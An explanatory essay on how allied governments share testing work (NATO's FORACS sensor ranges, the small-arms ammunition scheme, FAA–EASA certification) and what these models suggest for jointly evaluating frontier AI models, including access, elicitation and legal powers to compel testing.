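# Pooled testing among allied governments as a model for shared AI evaluation

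## What allied governments share when they test together

In pooled testing, several governments share the work of finding out whether a weapon, aircraft, medical device or piece of software performs as its maker claims and is safe enough to use. Allied states have tested together in this way for decades, mostly for practical reasons. Good test sites are expensive, experienced testers are scarce, and manufacturers that sell to many countries do not want to go through a version of the same trial for each. Since 2024, a group of nine countries and the European Union has tried to apply this approach to artificial intelligence, particularly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

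AI fits the older pattern imperfectly. A frontier model usually runs on computers that its developer controls and is replaced by a new version within months, so a government cannot buy one and test it as it would an engine. To test a model before release, a government needs the developer's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary, and few have such a law.

### Six things that partners can share

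"Testing together" covers arrangements that have little in common, so it helps to ask what exactly passes between the partners. There are six candidates.

| What partners can share | For a weapon or an aircraft | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A firing range or a wind tunnel | Secure computers on which the model runs |
| Method | The trial procedure, down to instrument settings | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, scoring rules |
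| Test items | Targets, or sample parts that each laboratory measures | Questions, coding tasks, simulated computer networks |
| Raw results | Instrument readings | Transcripts, logs and scores for each task |
| Certificate | A document stating that a design meets a standard | A statement that a model or its safeguards meet a standard |
| Final decision | Permission to fly, sell or field the product | Permission to release or use the model, or an order to withhold it |

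Partners can share any one of these without the rest. Two armies may fire missiles over the same range without sharing their readings. A regulator may accept a foreign certificate without seeing the measurements behind it. Governments are probably slowest to give up the final decision, since their own public will hold them responsible for it no matter who ran the test.

A pooled facility is a test site or organisation that several governments fund, oversee and use together, such as the NATO missile range on Crete, where several allied forces carry out live firings. Under mutual recognition, one government agrees to accept all or part of another's test results or certificates instead of repeating the work. For example, when the European aviation regulator reviews an American airliner, it relies on much of what its American counterpart has already certified. A joint exercise is a one-off trial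 in which several institutes test the same system by an agreed method and compare results. The American, British and Singaporean AI institutes ran one in 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch...* (2024), a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency.

### What an AI evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. It needs access to the model, a set of tasks, an effort to draw out the model's full ability, a scoring method, and an interpretation of the scores. A July 2026 evaluation with all of these parts examined how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI, the AI Security Institute that Britain founded in 2023, worked on it with the US government's AI testing centre, then called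 CAISI. The findings appeared in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Testers' access to a model limits which tests they can run and what they can learn. Because of Kimi K3's hosting arrangements, for instance, the two institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests. Testers most commonly use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive its output while the model stays on someone else's machines. This lets them observe only the model's behaviour. Whoever runs the interface may also be able to record the test questions, and a developer could use that record to train its next model.

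Access to a model's internals goes much further than access through an API. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs how the EU inspects general-purpose models, allows the Commission to ask for both, including the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, the weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and may require the developer to switch off logging that would track what the testers do. With the weights, a tester can run the model on its own computers, retrain it to see what lies behind its refusals, or study its internal computations. But a copy of the weights is nearly a copy of the product, so it is the hardest thing to ask a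 company for.

Test tasks make a concern measurable. For Kimi K3, the institutes used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and had the model try to turn each flaw into a working attack. They also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Attacking the network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Public tasks let anyone repeat a test, but developers can also train on them. Keeping tasks private prevents this but stops outsiders from repeating the test. Testers must also decide whether to examine the model alone or the whole system that users meet, including its filters and tools. The Singaporean institute has written guidance on testing whole systems, for which the field has no settled practice.

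A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the test didn't bring that ability out. Evaluators call their efforts to rule out the second cause *elicitation*. They reword prompts, supply tools, write software that lets the model work in many steps, and allow more attempts. The two institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the simulated network, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For comparison, they tested closed American models with system-level safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide ability; the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Such permissive conditions can reveal capabilities that ordinary testing would miss, as *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) observes, but they can also let a test affect the real world.

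Some scores are simple counts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. To compare models across different sets of tasks, the institutes used an approach inspired by item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. On their scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91%. Each score has a 95% confidence interval, and Kimi K3's was wider than the others because its score was based on ExploitBench alone.

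Interpreting the results means deciding what they imply outside the test. The institutes concluded from the single completed attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They added that their simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its builders had put there on purpose. A government with well-defended networks and one with poorly defended hospitals could reasonably interpret that result differently.

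Two honest testers can therefore differ at almost every point, and the 2024 exercise on Llama had already shown that small differences in method can affect the results.

### The Network

Allies do this work mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair.

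The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes made few commitments to each other. The Network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes it as a forum for technical organisations and sets four priorities: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. On testing, the members planned to work towards common best practices, which "may include" joint exercises and sharing the results of domestic tests, "as appropriate". They did not commit to giving each other access to models, sharing their results or accepting those of other members. Of the six things that partners can share, the Network's members mainly share methods.

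The new name came out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would become Network Coordinator. By then, the British and American institutes had also dropped "safety" from their names. In July 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) still listed the same ten members, with Britain coordinating.

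Since then, its members have worked on agreeing techniques. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary from February 2026, reports their agreement that evaluators should fix their objective before they start, report methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, give estimates of uncertainty, and check transcripts for faults. Members also agreed that testers may measure either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on the objective. They left open how much testers should publish. By their July meeting in Seoul, they had finished a first best-practice guide for third-party evaluators, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). On publication, the Canadian institute meanwhile proposed that evaluators be open about purpose and method but withhold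 hazardous material, such as test sets on chemical or biological weapons and successful ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

The members differ in both structure and aims. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) notes that each country has built its structure differently, which makes coordination harder. Britain, for example, combines policy and technical work in one ministry, while Japan's institute carries out directions from the Cabinet Office and several ministries. The American centre is now called CAISSI, and its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. NIST (2026) wrote in February that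 the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

### Who can compel access

Most members lack the legal power to make a company submit a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that UK AISI has tested more frontier models before release than most of its partners, yet depends on developers' goodwill, which only new legislation could change. UK AISI lost its early access to new American models for 17 days in autumn 2026, after the White House asked developers to withhold them. CAISSI also works through voluntary agreements with developers. The Japanese institute supports ministries and companies with research, guides and test tools, but does not regulate.

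South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute, founded in November 2024, a basis in law, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Operators of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations may have to manage risks across the model's life and report to the science ministry, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A duty to report would not by itself require operators to let the institute test their models. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, urged Korea to amend the act so that the institute could evaluate models already in use, which suggests that the act gave it no clear authority to do so. The ministry has also announced a grace period of at least one year, according to the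 Korean law firm Shin & Kim, so enforcement has barely begun.

The clear exception is the European Union. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for general-purpose models, to evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies with the law, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model and fine a provider that refuses. If it sees urgent danger and an apparent infringement, it can also order the provider to keep the model off the market temporarily, so it holds part of the final decision as well. These enforcement powers took effect only on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and that these asked for information,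 a lighter step than demanding access to a model. Staffing may limit the office more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. France benefits from the EU's powers indirectly, since the Commission holds them and the French institute does not.

Wählisch draws a general rule from the British case that an institute can identify a dangerous capability but cannot necessarily make a company submit a model for further tests, strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. That rule is the safest guide for Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Germany decided in June 2026 to found its own institute but has not yet settled what powers the institute will have.

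Voluntary access has drawbacks even when companies grant it. An institute that criticises a developer too sharply may jeopardise its next invitation, as Wählisch points out, while the developer can cite the government's test in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found. Voluntary access also leaves a government with little it can share with its allies, because a company that admits one institute has made no commitment to admit the others.

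### Four views and five questions

There are four main views on how allies should evaluate advanced AI.

- Supporters of a common facility want allies to fund and oversee one secure test organisation, which would obtain access to each model once and test it on behalf of all. They point to NATO's ranges and test centres, where states share costs that few would carry alone.
- Supporters of mutual recognition would leave each institute where it is and have governments accept one another's results, wholly or in part. Their model is aviation, in which one authority certifies a design and others validate it, meaning that they review the certified design without starting again.
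- Those who would test at home first hold that the government with authority over a developer should examine its model before any ally does. Frontier models bear on national security, they argue, and allies can have access or results later, on terms that the home government sets.
- Supporters of accredited private testers want governments to set the requirements and license independent organisations to do the work, much as EU states designate "notified bodies" to assess medical devices. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) makes a case of this kind, on the ground that safety claims about AI still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they have picked.

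The disagreement is about five issues. The first is comparability, because if two institutes test the same model and get different numbers, neither has much reason to rely on the other's. The second is secrecy, since developers guard their weights and governments guard their most sensitive test tasks, sometimes from close allies. The third is commercial rivalry, because a shared tester would see the unreleased products of competing companies. The fourth is the pass threshold, the result at which an authority treats a system as acceptable, along with its rule for handling uncertainty. Governments that agree on every measurement may still set different thresholds. The fifth is whether a shared scheme can survive a tester's serious mistake or a quarrel between the governments that pay for it.

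## The case for a common test facility: NATO's shared ranges and test centres

Supporters of a common facility first argue that it saves money. A test site needs much the same instruments whether it serves one country or eight, so states that share a site each pay only part of the cost. AI testing has similar fixed costs. A government needs secure computers, private test tasks and people who know how to draw out a model's abilities, and it also pays to run the model.

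A shared tester would also reduce the number of agreements needed. If each of the Network's ten members negotiated separately with five developers, they would need 50 agreements on access, security and publication, while a single shared tester would need five. Each developer would have only one outside team to vet, and would find that team harder to turn away than an institute from a small country.

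If institutes all follow one test manual, they do not have to trace disagreements that come only from testing differently. Each government can also compare this year's model with last year's, and together the members can build a record faster than any of them could alone. Small states probably gain most. Kenya is unlikely to build a laboratory on the scale of UK AISI's, but it could send two engineers to a shared one.

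If the common method contains a mistake, it affects every member at once. Testing at a second site would reveal a faulty instrument, but not a flaw in the manual that both sites follow.

NATO has run two shared testing schemes for decades. One checks warships' sensors and the other tests small-arms ammunition.

### FORACS: checking the sensors of allied warships

A warship's crew uses radar, sonar and a compass to work out where things are. If one of these instruments is off by a fraction of a degree, the crew may aim at the wrong spot or give an ally the wrong position. NATO's Naval Forces Sensor and Weapon Accuracy Check Sites (FORACS) measure such errors.

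Seven states signed the founding agreement in 1974: Denmark, Germany, Greece, Italy, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada joined twenty years later. According to a history by NUWC Division Newport (2025), the US Navy centre that runs the American range, the first site opened near Stavanger in Norway in 1978 and the second at Souda Bay on Crete in 1984. The third, at a US Navy range in the Bahamas, was already an American check site when it became affiliated with the NATO scheme in 1994, so the allies didn't have to build it.

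A steering committee with one representative from each of the eight members decides budgets. A four-person office at NATO headquarters in Brussels gives technical direction, checks the quality of the test procedures and keeps the records. It has no financial authority over the ranges. The members share a method, equipment and costs, but Norway, Greece and the United States each nominate the manager of the range they host and run the range under their own rules on spending, hiring and safety.

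#### A ship's visit

A navy ideally requests a place nine to twelve months ahead and sets aside two to five days for each ship. NATO FORACS's brochure for prospective users, *NATO Naval Forces Sensor and Weapon Accuracy Check Sites*, describes the steps that follow.

The visit begins with work in port, which usually takes a day. The test team briefs the crew, establishes the ship's centreline, and installs its own positioning equipment and a network to record data. It then uses the ship's plans to work out where each sensor sits relative to a single reference point. A target lies in a slightly different direction from each part of the ship, so if a radar stood 30 metres from the reference point and the team ignored the gap, the bearing of a target 5 kilometres away could be wrong by about a third of a degree. While the ship is still tied up, the team measures the error of the gyrocompass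 once it has settled, and the errors in the distances that radar and sonar report.

The ship then spends one day at sea if it is small, and typically two if it is a submarine or a ship of frigate size or larger. It manoeuvres so that its sensors detect targets from many angles and distances. The sonar targets are sound sources at surveyed points on the seabed. The radar targets include aircraft, a small boat and fixed reflectors, and the targets for optical sights are lights and towers. A test director, an engineer and two or three technicians work on board, while a control engineer ashore operates the targets and talks to the director by radio.

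The range's measurements must be more accurate than the ship's. Its satellite positioning system measures the ship's position to within tenths of a metre, its heading to within 0.03 degrees, and its pitch and roll to within 0.3 degrees. From these figures and the target's position, the team calculates the true bearing and distance and compares them with what the ship's sensor showed. Suppose a target's true bearing is 47.1 degrees and the radar shows 47.5. That 0.4-degree error would put a target 10 kilometres away about 70 metres from its real position. The range's own uncertainty about the ship's heading is only about 5 metres at that distance, so the team can be confident that the fault lies with the ship.

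Software plots the errors almost as they occur, so the team can repeat a doubtful run before the ship leaves. The ship and its national command receive preliminary results within 24 hours and a final report with all the plots and statistics, normally within 20 working days.

Germany's supply ship *Berlin* went through this process in October 2025. A team from the American range set up its equipment in Miami, then spent two days with the ship in the Bahamas, measuring its radars, optical sensors, inertial navigation and laser range finders. One member of the team came from the Norwegian range. Germany has now tested ships at all three sites. The sites use the same methods, time references and analysis software so that a ship should get the same result at any of them.

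#### Who sees the results

The common data bank does not give allies access to one another's results. The Brussels office and the American range hold the test data from all three sites, and use them to update accuracy standards for each nation and to carry out special analyses on request. But NATO FORACS promises that it will "never share national test data with anyone except the nation concerned". After the *Berlin*'s visit, the report went to Germany. Its allies could read in the news that the ship had done well, but they had no right to see how far off its radar had been.

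Members lose little under this rule. An ally that sails beside the *Berlin* mainly needs Germany to fix any fault, and Germany has good reason to do so. The rule probably also makes navies more willing to come, since a list of a warship's sensor errors would help an enemy.

#### What it costs

The sums are small by military standards. NATO's *IBAN Audit Report on the 2024 Financial Statements* (2026), from the alliance's board of auditors, shows that the Brussels office had a budget of €3.6 million in 2024, including money left over from 2023. It spent €1.6 million, about half of it on its four staff. At the end of 2024, the accounts held €9.0 million in advance contributions for 2025: €4.8 million for the American range, €2.0 million for the Norwegian, €1.2 million for the Greek and €1.1 million for the office. Advances normally cover about 80% of the coming year's budget, so the running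 costs of the whole scheme would probably be about €11 million in 2025. The same calculation gives about €8 million for 2024, and nearly all of the increase was for the American range.

Members share these running costs, and NATO's common investment fund pays for most major equipment. Navies from non-member states can also use the ranges for a daily charge, but those from outside NATO need approval from its governing council.

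The best evidence for buying equipment once is a recent contract for new systems to test radars and the receivers that detect other ships' radars. Norway bought them for all three ranges with more than €14 million from NATO's fund. The Norwegian Defence Materiel Agency expected to finish in autumn 2026, much faster and at significantly lower cost than NATO had first estimated, and gave the single purchase as the main reason. The agency was describing its own work and did not publish the size of the saving. The FORACS brochure is also promotional, but it gives a specific figure. It quotes a manager in the US submarine programme who estimated that using the shared test team saved more than $250,000 for each trial of a Virginia-class submarine.

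#### Where it is weak

FORACS is slow to change. In November 2015 the NCI Agency (2015), NATO's communications and information agency, agreed to replace the software that records and analyses the ranges' data. A first usable version was ready in September 2021, and the full version in 2024. Nine years may be tolerable for a system that measures radars on ships that serve for decades, but it would be too long for AI testing, because the models the tools were meant to examine would be out of use by the time the tools were ready.

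The scheme has also had administrative problems. NATO's *IBAN Audits on the 2015 and 2016 Financial Statements* (2018) found that the office had submitted its 2015 accounts almost four months late, had not reconciled its bank balances, and was keeping an emergency reserve that the rules did not allow. (The alliance later permitted the reserve, up to a fifth of the annual operating budget.) The auditors gave the 2024 accounts a clean opinion, but only after the office corrected material errors they had found. They have also asked whether the accounts should cover only the work of NATO's own staff or the executive branch of a separate project, a question that was still unsettled fifty years after the founding agreement. None of this seems to have harmed the measurements. But a shared AI tester would hold companies' most valuable secrets, and it would need more than four people and a part-time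 committee to protect them.

### Ammunition that any ally can fire

Navies use FORACS to learn about their own ships, while NATO's ammunition scheme puts a mark on the box so that allies can rely on each other's ammunition. A soldier who runs short should be able to take cartridges from an allied unit and fire them safely, without adjusting the weapon or its sights.

The allies agreed their first standard, for 7.62 mm cartridges, in 1957, and two years later a Canadian cartridge became the first to qualify. Pellegrino and Kirkman, who both helped to run the scheme's American test centre, describe the scheme in *NATO Small Arms Ammunition Interchangeability via Direct Evidence Testing* (2011). A group of national delegates, called Sub-Group 1, maintains two documents for each calibre. A standardisation agreement sets the cartridge's dimensions and required performance. A manual of proof and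 inspection prescribes the test equipment, the procedure, the number of rounds and the results that count as a pass or a failure.

Only a NATO government can submit a design, so a manufacturer cannot apply on its own. The government must already have declared the ammunition safe and suitable for its own forces, and must have bought or produced it. The scheme therefore builds on a judgment that one government has already relied on for its own soldiers' safety.

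#### From qualification to storage

Each cartridge design goes through qualification once. Testers measure chamber pressure, velocity and precision, and check things like waterproofing, corrosion and barrel wear. They also fire the cartridges from a set of weapons NATO has chosen to represent those in service. In 2011 the set included Belgian, British, German, Italian and American rifles and machine guns. Testers fire them at about −54, 22 and 52 degrees Celsius, using single shots and, where the weapon allows, automatic fire. A weapon can join the set only if it works with every design that has already qualified.

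A design that passes receives a number, and the government that submitted it may print NATO's symbol of interchangeability on the packaging. Pellegrino and Kirkman stress that only this symbol assures a soldier that the ammunition passed NATO testing. An older "design mark" on cartridges has no official meaning, and ammunition that carries it should fit a weapon but may not perform safely or as expected. Four years earlier, Geddes (2007), in *NATO Small Arms Ammunition Interchangeability via Direct Evidence Testing*, had told the same industry symposium that the design mark showed that ammunition met a NATO standard. Experts within one small scheme described the same mark this differently, so a label on an AI model would need a very plain definition.

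To keep the symbol, the government must send a sample from current production every year, and if several factories make the same design, it must send one from each. If a sample fails, everything produced since the last successful test loses its qualified status. The government must then remove the symbol or keep the ammunition away from multinational forces, and Sub-Group 1 decides what happens to earlier production. Stored ammunition undergoes further tests after 10, 15 and 20 years. AI developers update their products far more often than ammunition makers do, so a comparable scheme for AI would depend heavily on similar retesting rules.

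Two regional centres, at Pendine in Wales and Independence, Missouri, do the central testing. Britain and the United States fund, staff and manage them, so the other allies benefit from laboratories they do not have to maintain. In 2011 there were also ten national centres, which could check a design before a government submitted it and could test stored ammunition. Staff from the regional centres inspect the national centres, which Sub-Group 1 approves for particular calibres. This lets the smaller partners take part in the work while keeping standards consistent.

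By May 2011, 13 countries had qualified 97 ammunition designs. The tests had also exposed faults in guns. Geddes reports that ejection problems in Britain's L85A1 rifle led to an improvement programme and magazine problems in an Italian Beretta rifle led to a redesign. Defects in a Spanish rifle and a French machine gun led to their withdrawal from the set of test weapons. A national tester that fired only its own ammunition through its own guns could easily have missed some of these faults. Similarly, an AI evaluation task written at one institute may reveal a weakness that another institute's tasks miss.

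New standards have come slowly. Work on high-velocity 40 mm grenades began in 1991, and twenty years later the group was still resolving technical problems. Work on a 30 mm cartridge began in 2000, and the draft standard went out for ratification ten years later. The allies also spent years on a 25 mm standard, qualified two designs under it and stopped supporting it in 2008.

#### The reference correction

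Two centres that follow the same manual will still get slightly different readings, because barrels wear and sensors drift. Ammunition testers deal with this by means of a reference item, in this case cartridges from a special lot with agreed values for pressure and velocity. A US military specification, which Integrated Publishing reproduces, states the rule. Testers fire reference cartridges along with the new ones and compare the reference average with its agreed value. They then shift the result for the new cartridges by the difference:

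recorded value = measured value of new lot + (agreed value of reference − measured value of reference)

The figures below are invented, and show two laboratories that test the same new lot.

| Velocity in metres per second | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed value of the reference lot | 915 | 915 |
| Reference lot as measured that day | 921 | 911 |
| Correction | −6 | +4 |
| New lot as measured | 930 | 920 |
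| New lot as recorded | 924 | 924 |

Laboratory A's equipment reads 6 metres per second too high, so the laboratory subtracts 6 from its result for the new lot. Laboratory B's equipment reads 4 too low, so it adds 4. Their raw results differ by 10, but both record 924 metres per second after the correction. Neither laboratory needs to know why its equipment reads high or low.

The correction adds random error, because individual shots vary and the reference average is therefore uncertain. In long tests, the American specification calls for one reference cartridge for every two test cartridges. If a laboratory fires 60 test and 30 reference cartridges, and shots of each kind have a standard deviation of 8 metres per second, the standard error of the uncorrected average is 8/√60, or about 1.0 metres per second. After the correction it is 8 × √(1/60 + 1/30), or about 1.8. The laboratory accepts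 this small increase in random error to remove an error that would shift every result in the same direction.

The rule also assumes that the equipment misreads both lots by the same amount. Suppose Laboratory A's sensor reads 0.66% too high at every speed. Subtracting 6 is then almost exactly right for a cartridge measured at 930, but for one measured at 600 the true error is about 4, so the corrected value would be about 2 too low. Reference and test items therefore have to be alike. This is one reason to doubt whether a fixed reference model could do the same job for AI, where each new model may differ greatly from the last.

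### Looser ways of sharing sites

Allies can share test sites without a common method or a common organisation. Section 2350l of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2001, allows the Secretary of Defense, with the Secretary of State's concurrence, to agree with a foreign country or an international organisation that each may use the other's test ranges. The visitor pays the direct costs of its tests, and pays overheads only as far as the agreement specifies. Such a deal prevents the host from profiting from an ally and spares the visitor the cost of building a range, but each side still tests in its own way.

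For AI, this would mean one institute could rent time on another's secure computers or simulated networks. Such an arrangement would be far easier to negotiate than a joint organisation, but it would do little to make test results comparable and would not give the visiting institute a model to test.

NATO's Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) supports start-ups whose technology has both civilian and military uses, and gives them access to a network of affiliated test centres. By March 2024 the network had 182 centres in 28 member countries. They are existing laboratories and sites that keep their own owners and specialities, so DIANA works more like a directory with funding attached than a shared laboratory, which is why it could grow quickly. The centres cover too many technologies for a single test manual to make sense, so results from different centres may not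 be comparable.

### Who proposes a common facility for AI

The best-known proposals for joint AI institutions mostly concern research or the training of models, with testing as one part of a larger task.

The first of two relevant proposals in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would grow out of the Network in stages. The institutes would run the first evaluations of frontier models and develop their cooperation, while governments would agree safeguards at the international AI summits. The agency would then monitor whether countries complied and eventually try out inspections of data centres. It would mainly harmonise and check national systems of regulation, but would also promote research and help spread the benefits of AI. Within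 those national systems, Belfield expects government institutes and other independent testers to examine models, with structured access and perhaps the weights.

Belfield's other proposal, which goes much further, is for the United States to lead a partnership of allied governments and companies that would carry out frontier training runs together in highly secure facilities. It would start with a pilot project, expand if that went well, and in time absorb the remaining projects. Testers would no longer have to ask a company for access, since the governments would be partners in making the model. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a large company or a single state.

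Security is a serious argument for concentrating the work. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders. Protecting a few sites to the highest level would be cheaper than protecting many, although a thief who got into a shared site could steal more.

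To secure participation, Belfield proposes that only countries and companies that accept the rules should be able to obtain the advanced chips they need for large training runs. Belfield openly assumes that progress will continue to come largely from more computing power, and concedes that the case for these institutions becomes much weaker if better algorithms let developers do the same with less computing power. Belfield also expects that building the institutions could take years or decades.

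Other writers have proposed institutions between these two. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on large scientific collaborations such as the physics laboratory CERN. It would give researchers and engineers ample computing power and obtain models through agreements with leading developers. Of these proposals it comes closest to a common laboratory, but its purpose is research into making AI safe, and it would depend on developers' consent, as the national institutes do now. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further, proposing a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, with its member states enforcing a ban on everyone else. That would settle the question of access completely, but no major government has shown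 any sign of making the political concessions it would require.

#### The EU's testing facilities

The European Union already pays for shared AI test sites, though more modest ones. Since 2023, the EU and its member states have jointly funded four networks of testing and experimentation facilities, for farming and food, health care, manufacturing, and cities. Their combined budget is more than €220 million over five years, about half from the EU. A company with a nearly finished product, such as a weeding robot or software that reads medical scans, can test it in realistic conditions before selling it. The main intended users are small companies.

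These facilities show that European governments will share the cost of AI testing and spread the sites across many countries. They provide much weaker evidence about shared testing of frontier models. Companies come voluntarily for help getting a product to market, and the facilities have no power to approve or forbid anything. A frontier developer has less to gain from a visit than a maker of farm robots, who needs a field and some expert advice, because the developer already has its own computers and test staff.

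Article 84 of the EU's AI Act offers another route. It requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", which would test products and give independent technical advice when authorities ask for it. Combined with the AI Office's power to demand access to models, such a structure could become a pooled facility with legal backing, although it would serve only EU members.

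### Whose equipment is on the range

The NATO schemes work partly because governments own what they test, or have already bought it. Germany decides whether the *Berlin* goes to the range, hands over the ship's plans and wants to hear about every fault. An American official who submits a cartridge does not need to persuade the manufacturer. Frontier models usually belong to private companies, which may not want outsiders to find certain faults, or at least not to publish them. A shared laboratory would not by itself give the allies access to models to test. Shared wind tunnels are closer to the AI case in this respect, because their customers include competing aircraft makers.

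The FORACS rule on results would also need to change. Navies can keep their results to themselves because each navy repairs its own ships. But a danger that one country's testers find in an AI model may affect all the others, and none of the allies owns the model, so they need to see each other's results. The ammunition scheme is a better guide because its members see an official list of which designs have qualified and when each last passed a production test, and Sub-Group 1 discusses failures.

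A FORACS team can calculate the true bearing of a target and subtract it from the radar's reading to find the error, but AI testers have no independent figure for how often a model should succeed at a cyberattack if they brought out its full ability. A pooled AI tester could make its measurements consistent, but it would find it much harder to show that they were right.

Even so, the FORACS practice of having host countries run the ranges would suit AI rather well. An American frontier model could stay on computers in the United States, under American law, while testers from allied countries joined the team there, as the Norwegian did in the Bahamas. A small joint office would maintain the method and check that each site followed it. This arrangement would require much less of governments than Belfield's partnership, and much less of developers than sending their weights abroad.

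Allies could start with models they can test without a developer's voluntary cooperation. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and test those models. Governments also buy AI systems for their armed forces and ministries, and can make testing a condition of the contract. In both cases a shared facility could begin work under existing law. It would then have equipment and a method ready if developers of unreleased models later agreed, or were required, to take part.

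## The case for recognising each other's tests: aircraft certification

Allies can also avoid repeating one another's tests through mutual recognition, which does not require a joint laboratory. Each state keeps its own testers and laws, and trade secrets can stay with the regulator that already sees them. Governments do not have to negotiate a treaty body or agree who pays for it.

Governments that recognise each other's tests save work because only one of them has to do the full evaluation. Suppose that a full evaluation of a new model takes a team six weeks, and that checking another institute's evaluation takes one. Ten governments that each ran a full evaluation would need 60 team-weeks. If one ran it and nine checked it, they would need 15. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that similar evaluations across regions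 would also make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders and easier for new firms to enter the market.

Mutual recognition is also easy to start and to leave. Two governments can limit an agreement to the tests they already trust and widen it later. If one of them loses confidence in the other, it can resume its own testing, because it still has its testers.

Governments use forms of mutual recognition for secure software and for audits of medical-device makers. One of the most detailed arrangements is in aviation, between the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

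### One airliner, two certificates

The two agencies follow EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, 86 pages of rules under a US–EU aviation safety agreement. The current version, Revision 7, took effect in November 2023, and the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page lists one amendment since, from June 2025.

Under Revision 7, the FAA and EASA must each treat the other's certification as its own. Their rules still differ, and an aircraft sold in both markets has to satisfy both sets, since sometimes the American standard is stricter and sometimes the European one is. But the agencies share the checking, so EASA's staff check European aircraft against American rules on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA does the same for EASA with American aircraft.

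Suppose a European company designs a new airliner and wants to sell it in the United States. EASA, the home authority, first decides which safety and environmental requirements apply to the design, along with any exemptions and any special conditions for new features that the existing rules don't cover. The company must then show that the aircraft meets each requirement. If it does, EASA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

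The company can apply for American approval during EASA's review or after it. Waiting is risky because an American requirement that nobody considered earlier may force a late design change or new tests. If the reviews run side by side, the agencies can agree on a single list of requirements and divide some of the checks, and both certificates should arrive at about the same time.

The application goes to the FAA through EASA. It sets out the American rules the company expects will apply, how the company will show that it meets them, and which features are new or unusual. The FAA has 10 working days to acknowledge the application and 30 to ask for anything missing.

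EASA also classifies the project as "Basic" or "Non-Basic", which determines how closely the FAA may review it. A new airliner is always Non-Basic, so the classification matters more for changes to an existing aircraft, which can be either. If the FAA disagrees with EASA's classification, it can mark the case for later review, but it must process the application as EASA classified it.

American engineers then get to know the aircraft in meetings that EASA arranges, and usually in flight. They look for problems that nobody could have noticed until there was an aircraft to fly, and work out what special training American pilots will need. They are not allowed to use the flights to repeat EASA's tests.

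From this the FAA draws up a work plan, which lists the points it will examine itself. It may include only certain kinds of issue, such as:

- technology that is new to the FAA as a whole (it is not enough that the team assigned to the project has never seen it);
- a use of existing technology that throws doubt on the assumptions behind it;
- a new method of showing that the design meets a rule;
- anything on the FAA's public list of safety concerns for that class of aircraft.

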